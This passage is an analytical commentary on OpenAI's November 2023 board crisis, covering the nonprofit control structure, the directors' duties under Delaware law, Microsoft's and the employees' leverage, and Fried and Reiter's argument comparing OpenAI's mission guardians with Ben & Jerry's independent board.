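# Harvard Law School Forum Commentary on OpenAI's November 2023 Board Crisis

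## The Forum, OpenAI's structure in 2023 and the five days of the crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By 22 November he had his job back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. Unusually, a charity controlled OpenAI, and investors who had committed billions of dollars had agreed that the charity's mission would come before their own interests. That mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do) safely and for everyone's benefit. The crisis was the first serious test of this arrangement, and specialists in corporate governance, the study of who controls a company and for what purpose, have argued about it since.

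### The Forum and its posts

Some of that argument has appeared on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (the Forum), a blog that Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, founded in 2006. According to its own page, *About the HLS Forum on Corporate Governance*, the Forum has published more than 10,000 posts by more than 5,000 contributors, and over 800 law review articles and regulatory materials have cited them. Most contributors are law professors, partners at law firms and consultants, and many posts condense a longer paper or a memo to clients. Harvard Law School says contributors have also included two chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal judge Richard Posner, and Lloyd Blankfein when he ran Goldman Sachs. Leo Strine, as chief justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs most large American companies, called the Forum "required reading among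 the intelligentsia" of the field. The Harvard programmes that sponsor the Forum take no position on what it publishes, so its posts on the OpenAI crisis represent their contributors' views, not Harvard's.

Two of the Forum's posts bear directly on the crisis, and an author's outside work is relevant to both. The earlier post, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, appeared on 28 October 2023, three weeks too early to cover the firing. It describes how Anthropic, a rival AI company, gave a group of trustees the power to elect a growing share of its directors. John Morley, who teaches law at Yale, wrote it with David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. They write in the first paragraph that they served as Anthropic's outside counsel in designing and drafting the arrangement. They therefore know well how it works, but are not impartial about whether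 it is a good idea.

The later post, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Harvard Law School professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, appeared on 11 May 2026. It compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and argues that directors whose job is to protect a mission can do too much as well as too little. The post summarises a working paper of the same title, Fried and Reiter (2026). Only the paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes it discusses. He does not say which dispute, and the paper discusses at length both OpenAI and the fights between Ben & Jerry's directors and its owner, Unilever. Fried and Reiter also thank Morley for comments, along with Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board in the deal that brought Altman back. These connections don't discredit the argument,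 but they reflect how few people write about these boards.

The crisis did not dominate the Forum. In the week of 15 to 21 December, a month after the firing, the titles in the Forum's *Yearly Archives* (2023) covered topics such as climate disclosure, executive pay and insider trading, and none named OpenAI. The archive is large, though, and may well hold other posts that touch on the crisis.

### Who owned OpenAI and who controlled it

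Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI, Inc. in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation with charitable tax status. Its original purpose was to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Under its certificate of incorporation, the directors (the nonprofit board) were the corporation's only legal members, so only they could elect or remove directors.

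Donations soon fell short of what the directors wanted to build. In 2019, as Fried and Reiter recount, the board moved the operating business and all its employees into a new for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, in order to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Two more entities sat between the charity and this subsidiary. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, traced the chain during the crisis itself, in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), an article on its own website. Put together with Fried and Reiter's ownership figures, it looks like this:

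| Entity | Who owned it | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the charity | Nobody; a nonprofit has no owners | Its own directors, who elected one another |
| An intermediate limited liability company | OpenAI, Inc. | The nonprofit board |
| A holding company | The charity's side, employees and outside investors | The intermediate company, and so the nonprofit board |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company that made ChatGPT | The holding company (51%) and Microsoft (49%) | The nonprofit board |

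Money came in at the bottom two levels, while the top level controlled appointments. The nonprofit board hired and fired the chief executive. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on that board. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Fortune (2023) that the directors "can essentially take decisions unilaterally". Only a minority of the board could hold a financial interest in the company, and the directors who counted as independent, who at the time included Altman, could hold none.

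Each investor received a written warning that they might lose their entire investment, that OpenAI's mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that they would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

They had also accepted a cap on their returns, which is why the company was called a "capped-profit company". Glass Lewis gives the cap as 100 times the amount invested. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If that stake had earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received the remaining $2 billion.

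The multiple varied among investors. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in 2019, it applied the 100-times figure to its first round of investors and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft's terms are harder to determine because OpenAI did not file the company's operating agreement, the contract that sets out who gets what, and Delaware does not require limited liability companies to do so. A cap of 100 times on $13 billion would have been $1.3 trillion, about fifteen times the $86 billion at which a share sale then in preparation valued the whole company. In 2023, a cap that high would have mattered to investors only in the very distant future, but they had already given up control.

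### 17 to 22 November 2023

Three directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) left OpenAI's board during 2023, and nobody had replaced them when the board fired Altman. The six remaining directors were Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. With six directors, removing Altman took four votes, which came from Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley.

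At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he had been removed as chief executive and director. The board immediately announced the decision and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found out one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Fortune relayed. Brockman resigned in protest that day, and three senior researchers followed him.

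Investors spent Saturday trying to reverse the decision. Microsoft, which had publicly expressed confidence in OpenAI's new leadership, was privately pressing the board to reinstate the previous leadership. Thrive Capital, the venture capital firm leading the planned share sale, and OpenAI's senior managers also campaigned for this. The technology site The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but then let the deadline pass.

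On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, two days into the job, intended to rehire them, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the livestreaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly declined the post. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also turned down a possible merger with OpenAI. In a memo to staff the four directors defended the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft responded within hours by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

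On Monday 20 November, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Fried and Reiter put the number of signatories at 700 of 770 employees; a later count was 745. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. The firing had needed the support of four directors, and only three still defended it. That evening, Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed, wherever Altman ended up working.

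In its article, published on Tuesday, Glass Lewis treated Altman's move to Microsoft as settled. But news of a deal broke that night, and on Wednesday 22 November the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive.

Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct, and neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings. On paper, the charity controlled the company just as it had the week before.

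### Why the board acted

The directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples at the time and did not mention safety. An internal memo that Axios obtained ruled out malfeasance, and Shear, after taking over, denied that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

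Journalists nonetheless found plenty of disagreement about safety. Drawing on their reporting, Fried and Reiter write that the directors apparently acted at least partly out of concern that Altman was rushing products to market and not being open about it. They also mention a quarrel between Altman and Toner over a research paper in which she had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But they concede that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. This uncertainty deserves more attention than the short Forum version gives it, because Fried and Reiter go on to claim that the firing defeated its purpose, which they can't establish without knowing what the purpose was.

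The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had agreed to. It interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that WilmerHale had concluded that the directors acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and expressly ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as the cause. The new board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman also regained his board seat, and Fortune (2024) reported that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo were joining the board with him.

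On its face, the WilmerHale review is the most thorough inquiry anyone has made, and it contradicts the safety explanation, but it is very hard to check. The lawyers worked for a committee of the new board formed in the settlement, and OpenAI published only a few paragraphs of summary. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that no written report had ever come out, which surprised many employees and executives who had expected one. Outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale got from 30,000 documents to its conclusion about safety, or how narrowly it defined "safety".

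The narrowness matters because two months later, in a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner accused Altman of having withheld information from the board for years. She said that the directors had not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had come to the board with screenshots and accounts of what they called psychological abuse. Toner lost her seat in the affair and has a strong reason to justify herself. Still, her account shows how the board's statement, the press reports and WilmerHale's finding could all be roughly right, even if there was no dispute over any particular product. If the directors believed that Altman was misinforming them about safety checks, among other things, they had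 both a trust problem and a safety problem, because they had no other good way of knowing what the company was doing.

Other evidence supports her account. According to The New Yorker, Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and documents at the board's request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying to senior managers and the board, particularly about safety. They compiled the file before the firing, so it was not an attempt to justify the decision afterwards. But it is one-sided, and Sutskever, its main author, changed sides within three days of the vote. He confirmed under oath in October 2025 that he had written a long memo of this kind for the independent directors, and said that most of the screenshots in it had come from Murati.

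He gave that testimony in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018. Musk first sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement. He dropped the case that June and filed a similar one in August, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. The main dispute was over what the founders had promised one another, and the events of November 2023 were part of the background. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), Musk wanted to dismantle the for-profit arm and remove Altman, while Altman wanted vindication for the path he had taken. The writer was critical of both men and argued that, whichever of them prevailed, safety would still depend on "whether the right individual has good judgment on a particular Tuesday". Altman remains chief executive.

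## Why the board could fire Altman but could not keep him out

### Whom a charity's directors serve

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. If they fulfill both, courts defer to them and will not judge whether their decisions were wise. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware company law, calls this deference the business judgment rule.

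A charity has no stockholders, so its directors must be loyal to something else, which the Delaware Supreme Court identified in a case about a family foundation. Fred Kirby II was the only remaining member of the foundation, which his grandfather had endowed, and only members could elect its directors. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members. His three siblings, who sat on the board with him, found out two years later and tried to rewrite the bylaws to make themselves the members instead. Fred and the new members then voted the siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them on the public's behalf.

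The siblings lost. Walsh (1991) wrote for the court in *Oberly v. Kirby* that judges can no more second-guess the people who run a charity than the directors of a business. Because the siblings had no financial claim on the foundation, the court asked only whether Fred had harmed it or its beneficiaries, or had profited personally. Deceiving his siblings was not enough. But Walsh also held that a charity's limited purpose puts the people in charge under "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They exceed the corporation's powers if they clearly threaten those goals or jeopardize the assets.

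Most of this helps OpenAI's nonprofit board. An abrupt, secretive removal is not unlawful in itself, and Delaware's courts have let charities remove people who objected strongly. *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, describes a 2014 case in which a judge upheld the Sudan Relief Fund board's removal of a director who argued that his colleagues had breached their duties and the bylaws.

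Besides warning its investors in writing, OpenAI said on its website that the nonprofit board's "principal beneficiary" was "humanity, not OpenAI investors", a line Glass Lewis quoted during the crisis. This wording is legally imprecise, because the directors owed their duties to the corporation and its charitable purpose. A member of the public could not sue them for neglecting humanity. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can go to court to enforce such duties. Still, investors who lost money because the board put the mission first could hardly claim it had been disloyal to them.

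The fullest defence of the directors on these lines appeared on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's counterpart to the Forum. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) pointed out that most of the directors who removed Altman had no stake in the for-profit entities. These directors seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him, or even tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes. If so, it argued, they were doing what their duties required. Toner's later testimony in the Musk trial supports this account of the directors' worries. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was "no one single cause", only a pattern relating to Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight".

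### Care, and harm to the mission

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving their company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without informing themselves properly. Gross negligence is hard to prove, but good motives do not excuse it.

By Sutskever's account, OpenAI's board prepared badly. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he relied heavily on Murati's word for his 52-page memo on Altman. The memo named people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever had not spoken to several of those involved, and he could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. Asked why he had not checked with them, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees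 to feel strongly about the firing either way.

This testimony is damaging, but it needs some discounting because OpenAI's lawyer drew out most of it and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his legal fees. The other directors also had some evidence of their own that the board was poorly informed. According to depositions examined by the technology news site GeekWire, Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he probably hadn't emailed them about this release. A court would probably have let the firing stand, as WilmerHale's lawyers did when they concluded that it was within the directors' discretion.

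The duty to protect the charity's goals and assets is a harder problem for the board. OpenAI, Inc. had almost nothing of value except its control of the capped-profit company. During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think OpenAI was in them. In *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson treated the question as still open.

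Toner's reply has some logic, because a charity that exists to make AGI safe could reasonably close a company that was making AGI dangerous. But closing it would help only if the dangerous work then stopped. If the same people carried on with the same research at Microsoft, with no charity above them, the directors would have lost the company without making anyone safer. Toner came to see Microsoft's offer as important for this reason. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her testimony that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit mission. The board's duty to that mission, which had justified firing Altman, could therefore also justify taking him back.

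### What Microsoft had instead of a vote

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Luciano-Adams reported, from documents at the trial, that Microsoft's agreement set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment, with further increases from 2025. That multiple is far below the 100-times cap on OpenAI's first investors, but the target return was large enough to give Microsoft a strong interest in who ran the company.

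Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers. *Amoral Drift* cites an interview in which Altman conceded that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. In return, Nadella testified, Microsoft got OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence to sell products based on its technology, although OpenAI could still sell them too. Piedmont Exedra (2026) added that Microsoft could place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI.

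The licence made Microsoft much less vulnerable to a collapse of OpenAI. Nadella had boasted in a podcast interview that "we are below them, above them and around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reported that, when questioned about this at the trial, he said he had been talking about the technology, and that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear". The nonprofit board's one source of contractual leverage was its right, under the terms of the time, to cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. But that would have been little use if the people who would build those models had moved to Microsoft.

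Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella described the company as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" for technology it might otherwise have developed itself, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. Yet Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board. Murati phoned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. This was more notice than the one minute journalists first reported, but still too little for Microsoft to do anything about the firing.

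GeekWire found a 2019 OpenAI memo giving Microsoft an effective veto over "Major Decisions" at the capped-profit company, including mergers, dissolution and changes of structure. This did not protect Altman's job, but it may have narrowed the board's options after he was fired. The board explored a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that he had opposed it, while his colleagues were much more receptive. Even if Anthropic had agreed, Microsoft might have been able to block the merger under the 2019 terms.

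Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing a place for OpenAI's staff to go. On Saturday evening Nadella texted Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Lawyers had finished the paperwork and could file it when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had yet to earn. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella put the figure at up to $29 billion in his trial testimony. He also denied in that testimony that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. In his deposition he said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor.

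### The employees' threat

Staff had begun rallying to Altman before Microsoft publicly offered them anything. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of staff had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Part of the reason was surely attachment to two popular leaders and anger at a decision nobody had explained.

Employees also had a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, which they had had few chances to sell, and Thrive's planned share sale was one of them. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, according to *Amoral Drift*, up from $29 billion the year before. A stake worth $1 million at the old valuation was worth about $2.8 million at the new one. During the crisis, employees looked likely to lose that money. Outside investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares,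 and some considered writing their own stakes down to zero. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the staff's protest letter would have carried more weight without this financial interest.

An employee who threatens to quit over a boardroom decision usually has little leverage. Leaving means giving up unvested shares, and the company can replace one person. But once Altman's firing had put the share sale in doubt, employees who stayed at OpenAI might be left with worthless shares. Microsoft's offer then meant they would lose much less by leaving. They could move together, under Altman, to a company that already had the computers and a licence to much of their work, and they might recover what they had given up.

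After that, each new signature on the letter encouraged others to sign by making OpenAI a worse place to stay. Anyone who remained would have few researchers left to work with. By the time the letter had around 700 signatures, even people who thought the directors were right had a reason to sign.

The board still had all its legal powers. It could choose the chief executive and refuse to resign. But Microsoft owned the servers and would have employed most of the people. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine: "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

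Nobody knows how many employees would actually have left. Microsoft had good reasons to prefer a working OpenAI to a $25 billion hiring bill, and some of those who signed may have been bluffing. But the directors could find out only by risking the whole company. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the threats and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Sutskever called his change of sides "a Hail Mary" to save the company, and testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

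Microsoft then also influenced who would replace the directors. In text messages on 21 November, Altman discussed candidates with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist and former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott gave one candidate a "Strong strong no." One of Nadella's own suggestions, Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board the following March. GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". Musk's lawyers selected the messages to support his case, and Nadella testified that OpenAI's side had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. That was legally true, but the board had just given way to the threat of a mass move to Microsoft, so it was in a poor position to reject Microsoft's advice.

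### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft's seat was modest by comparison. When OpenAI completed Altman's return on 29 November 2023, it gave Microsoft a non-voting place on the board, according to Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023). NDTV explained that Microsoft's observer could attend meetings and see confidential information but could not vote, including on the choice of directors. This dealt with Nadella's complaint about surprises and left formal control with the charity.

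Microsoft gave up its board observer seat on 9 July 2024, after little more than seven months. It wrote that the new board had made "significant progress" and that an observer was no longer necessary. Chan (2024) noted in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies* that regulatory pressure may also have been a reason, since competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership. EU officials had already decided that their merger rules did not apply, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Microsoft ditches OpenAI board observer seat amid regulatory scrutiny*, but scrutiny continued. OpenAI decided to have no board observers and promised its main partners and investors regular meetings instead.

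Both explanations may be true, and the seat was easy for Microsoft to give up. It had made Microsoft better informed, but the company's leverage in November 2023, when it had no seat, came from its money, servers and licence.

### A narrow board or a flawed structure

Glass Lewis, writing before the crisis was over, mainly blamed the people on the board. It thought the directors had deep experience that was too narrowly focused on the risks of emerging technology, and that they seemed "oblivious to the motivations of several key groups of stakeholders". In its view, they understood the dangers of AI but not the company itself, or what would happen if they alienated its investors and employees. Glass Lewis did allow that the directors might have been fulfilling their duties by protecting a mission that put safety first.

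*Amoral Drift* puts more of the blame on the structure. It takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that public companies gradually shed their social commitments. In their model, a buyer bids for a company, planning to make it more profitable by making it "dirty". Each small shareholder knows one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell, and directors who fear such a bid make the company dirtier themselves. OpenAI's founders guarded against pressure from shareholders by giving them no votes. According to the chapter, they "solved for the wrong variable", because the dangerous pressure came from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who have a large share in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Like ordinary shareholders, they can sell or complain, but they can also stop the work.

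The chapter considers ways to avoid creating superstakeholders but expresses little confidence in any of them. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and a three-year share award would do little to discourage harm that appears decades later. The company could also pay staff in cash, using loans it wouldn't have to repay if it kept to its mission, but few lenders would offer those terms.

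The two diagnoses overlap. *Amoral Drift* also suggests that the directors were too far from daily work to sense how employees and Microsoft would react, and Sutskever's testimony about haste and inexperience supports Glass Lewis's diagnosis. But they differ over whether a better board could have kept Altman out. Glass Lewis is right if most employees would have stayed had the directors checked the memo, lined up a permanent successor, and explained the firing to staff and Microsoft on the first day. It would help to know how many employees signed the letter because nobody had given them a reason for the firing, and whether more experienced boards have removed popular founders at companies where staff held similar equity.

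*Amoral Drift* would be better supported if employees with the most unsold equity had signed the letter first, or if those with little to lose had held back. It would be weaker if salaried staff at ordinary charities revolted just as readily when a board removed a leader they liked. The early messages of loyalty to Altman and Sutskever's indifference to his own shares suggest that equity was not the only motive. But loyalty alone would not have given 700 people somewhere else to work, and a more experienced board would still have depended on Microsoft's servers.

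## Fried and Reiter's argument that mission guardians can do too much

In their Forum post, Fried and Reiter argue that directors on boards like OpenAI's may do too little for the mission, but may also do too much and so harm both the mission and investors. Most critics of such boards expect them to be too weak. In December 2023 Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate law, argued in the Harvard Business Review that AI companies' need for cash would overwhelm even creative governance, and *Amoral Drift* later made a similar case about employees with equity.

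### Mission guardians and double trouble

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override a company's investors to protect a social mission. In the full paper, they write that founders who set up such an arrangement believe that the company should benefit society, that directors chosen by investors won't make sure it does, and that guardians can represent society instead. But Fried and Reiter call the guardians "agents without principals" because society cannot instruct or dismiss them.

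Investors can usually replace a company's directors and tie their pay to the share price, but neither method works on guardians. Investors can't easily remove them, and nobody can tie their pay to how much they benefit humanity, because nobody can measure that. Guardians may owe legal duties to the company, but at the three companies in the paper (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic) those duties leave them free to put the mission ahead of profit. Guardians can therefore be so timid that they give in to investors, or so reckless that they start a fight that sets the mission back. The theory explains why both are possible but doesn't predict which will happen.

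Fried and Reiter use "double trouble" to mean that guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of their mission, as the guardians themselves see it. If guardians cost investors money but advanced the mission, the arrangement worked. Under this definition, Fried and Reiter don't have to judge whether the mission was good, but they need to know what the guardians were trying to achieve.

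### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it both for profit and for causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value, and in 2000 Unilever bought the company. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power. It kept control of finance and operations and chose the chief executive. An eleven-member board was responsible for the social mission and the "essential integrity of the brand", and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed two of the eleven. The other nine were independent directors who elected one another, and only a majority of them could remove one.

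For two decades, Unilever and the directors kept their arguments private. The directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected.

The arrangement broke down over Avi Zinger, who had made Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence in Israel since the late 1980s and sold it both there and in the West Bank and other territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the directors to stop the sales beyond those borders around 2014, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, increasingly focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It would leave the occupied territories but "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". Ben & Jerry's chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added that promise against the directors' wishes,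 and they publicly disowned it. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Fried and Reiter think leaving the territories would have meant leaving Israel too.

Unilever bore most of the backlash. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger and some of Unilever's shareholders sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very quickly, and that its chief executive, Alan Jope, later resigned. Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *Harvard Law*, puts the fall in market value at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

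The directors may not have caused much of this. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, and the initial drop of up to 6% came around the time it published disappointing results. Fried and Reiter cite a news story for the drop whose headline attributes it to rising commodity prices. The headline they cite on Jope's departure mentions a "GSK debacle" (a failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business) and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, so the ice cream dispute may have contributed to his departure. The lawsuits and political attacks certainly harmed Unilever, but nobody has shown that they cost it billions.

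The damage to the mission is better documented. Zinger had been a licensee whose contract was about to expire. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights he needed to run the business himself, including rights to the Hebrew and Arabic brand names, which let him sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked.

In the Forum post, Fried and Reiter write that the directors had called selling in Israel inconsistent with their mission. But in their own complaint, as the paper quotes it, the directors mentioned only the West Bank. The claim that they wanted to leave Israel entirely is partly an inference from Israeli law and Mittal's activism. Zinger can now sell in the West Bank permanently, so the decision backfired even if the directors objected only to sales there.

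The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups of Mittal's choosing, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. Fried and Reiter treat this money as another cost that the directors imposed on Unilever. The directors presumably saw the promised money, at least $25 million in total, as progress for the mission. But Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable, and the two sides are still in court over missed payments.

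Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands, and it completed the separation in December 2025, making The Magnum Ice Cream Company the new owner of Ben & Jerry's. The Forum post presents the spin-off as permanently protecting Unilever from the guardians, while the paper says only that escaping them may have been part of Unilever's motive. The protection is incomplete because Unilever kept just under 20% of Magnum, according to Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*.

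Magnum moved quickly against the directors. It changed the bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. They challenged these changes in a lawsuit they had begun against Unilever in 2024. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports his finding that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. But he let them contest the new eligibility rules. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry’s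 legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (2026) reports Cohen's argument that the company added them improperly.

These events make it harder to call Ben & Jerry's guardians "fully insulated", meaning that investors had no way to remove them. Fried and Reiter, writing before the ruling, pointed out that the legality of Magnum's changes was in dispute and that everyone, including Unilever, had acted for more than four years as if the directors could not be removed. This is a good answer for 2021, because directors who believe they are secure will act as if they are. But if the new rules survive, a determined owner could perhaps have removed the directors all along, and OpenAI would be the only clear case of full insulation.

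By December 2026, Ben & Jerry's sales had grown 9% so far that year, according to Brady (2026) in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*. But the brand's charitable foundation, one of the mission's old guardians, said it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum disputes this account.

### How OpenAI fits the pattern

At OpenAI, the guardians were the nonprofit's directors, and the investors were Microsoft and the funds that had bought into the capped-profit company. OpenAI's nonprofit status probably required these directors to stay in charge once investors came in, whereas Unilever and Ben & Jerry's had negotiated their arrangement freely. The directors also had far more power than their counterparts at Ben & Jerry's, who could veto a trademark licence but not direct the company's money or staff.

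Fried and Reiter argue that firing Altman endangered OpenAI's investors and may also have hurt its mission. They write that the firing nearly wiped out the company, because 700 of its 770 employees (91%) threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors apparently wanted a safer OpenAI, but Altman came back, most of the directors left, and the reportedly most safety-minded researchers, including Murati and Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

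Fried went a little further in an interview with Gioino, saying it seemed that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety". He added that he was not calling the directors bad people or saying they had done the wrong thing.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. They are probably right, but mainly because such directors would have had little reason to provoke one. A board that answered to Microsoft and Thrive would have been very reluctant to fire Altman during a share sale. It would have spared investors the crisis, but we can't tell from this whether it would have made OpenAI safer.

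### Why Hershey, Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Patagonia don't count

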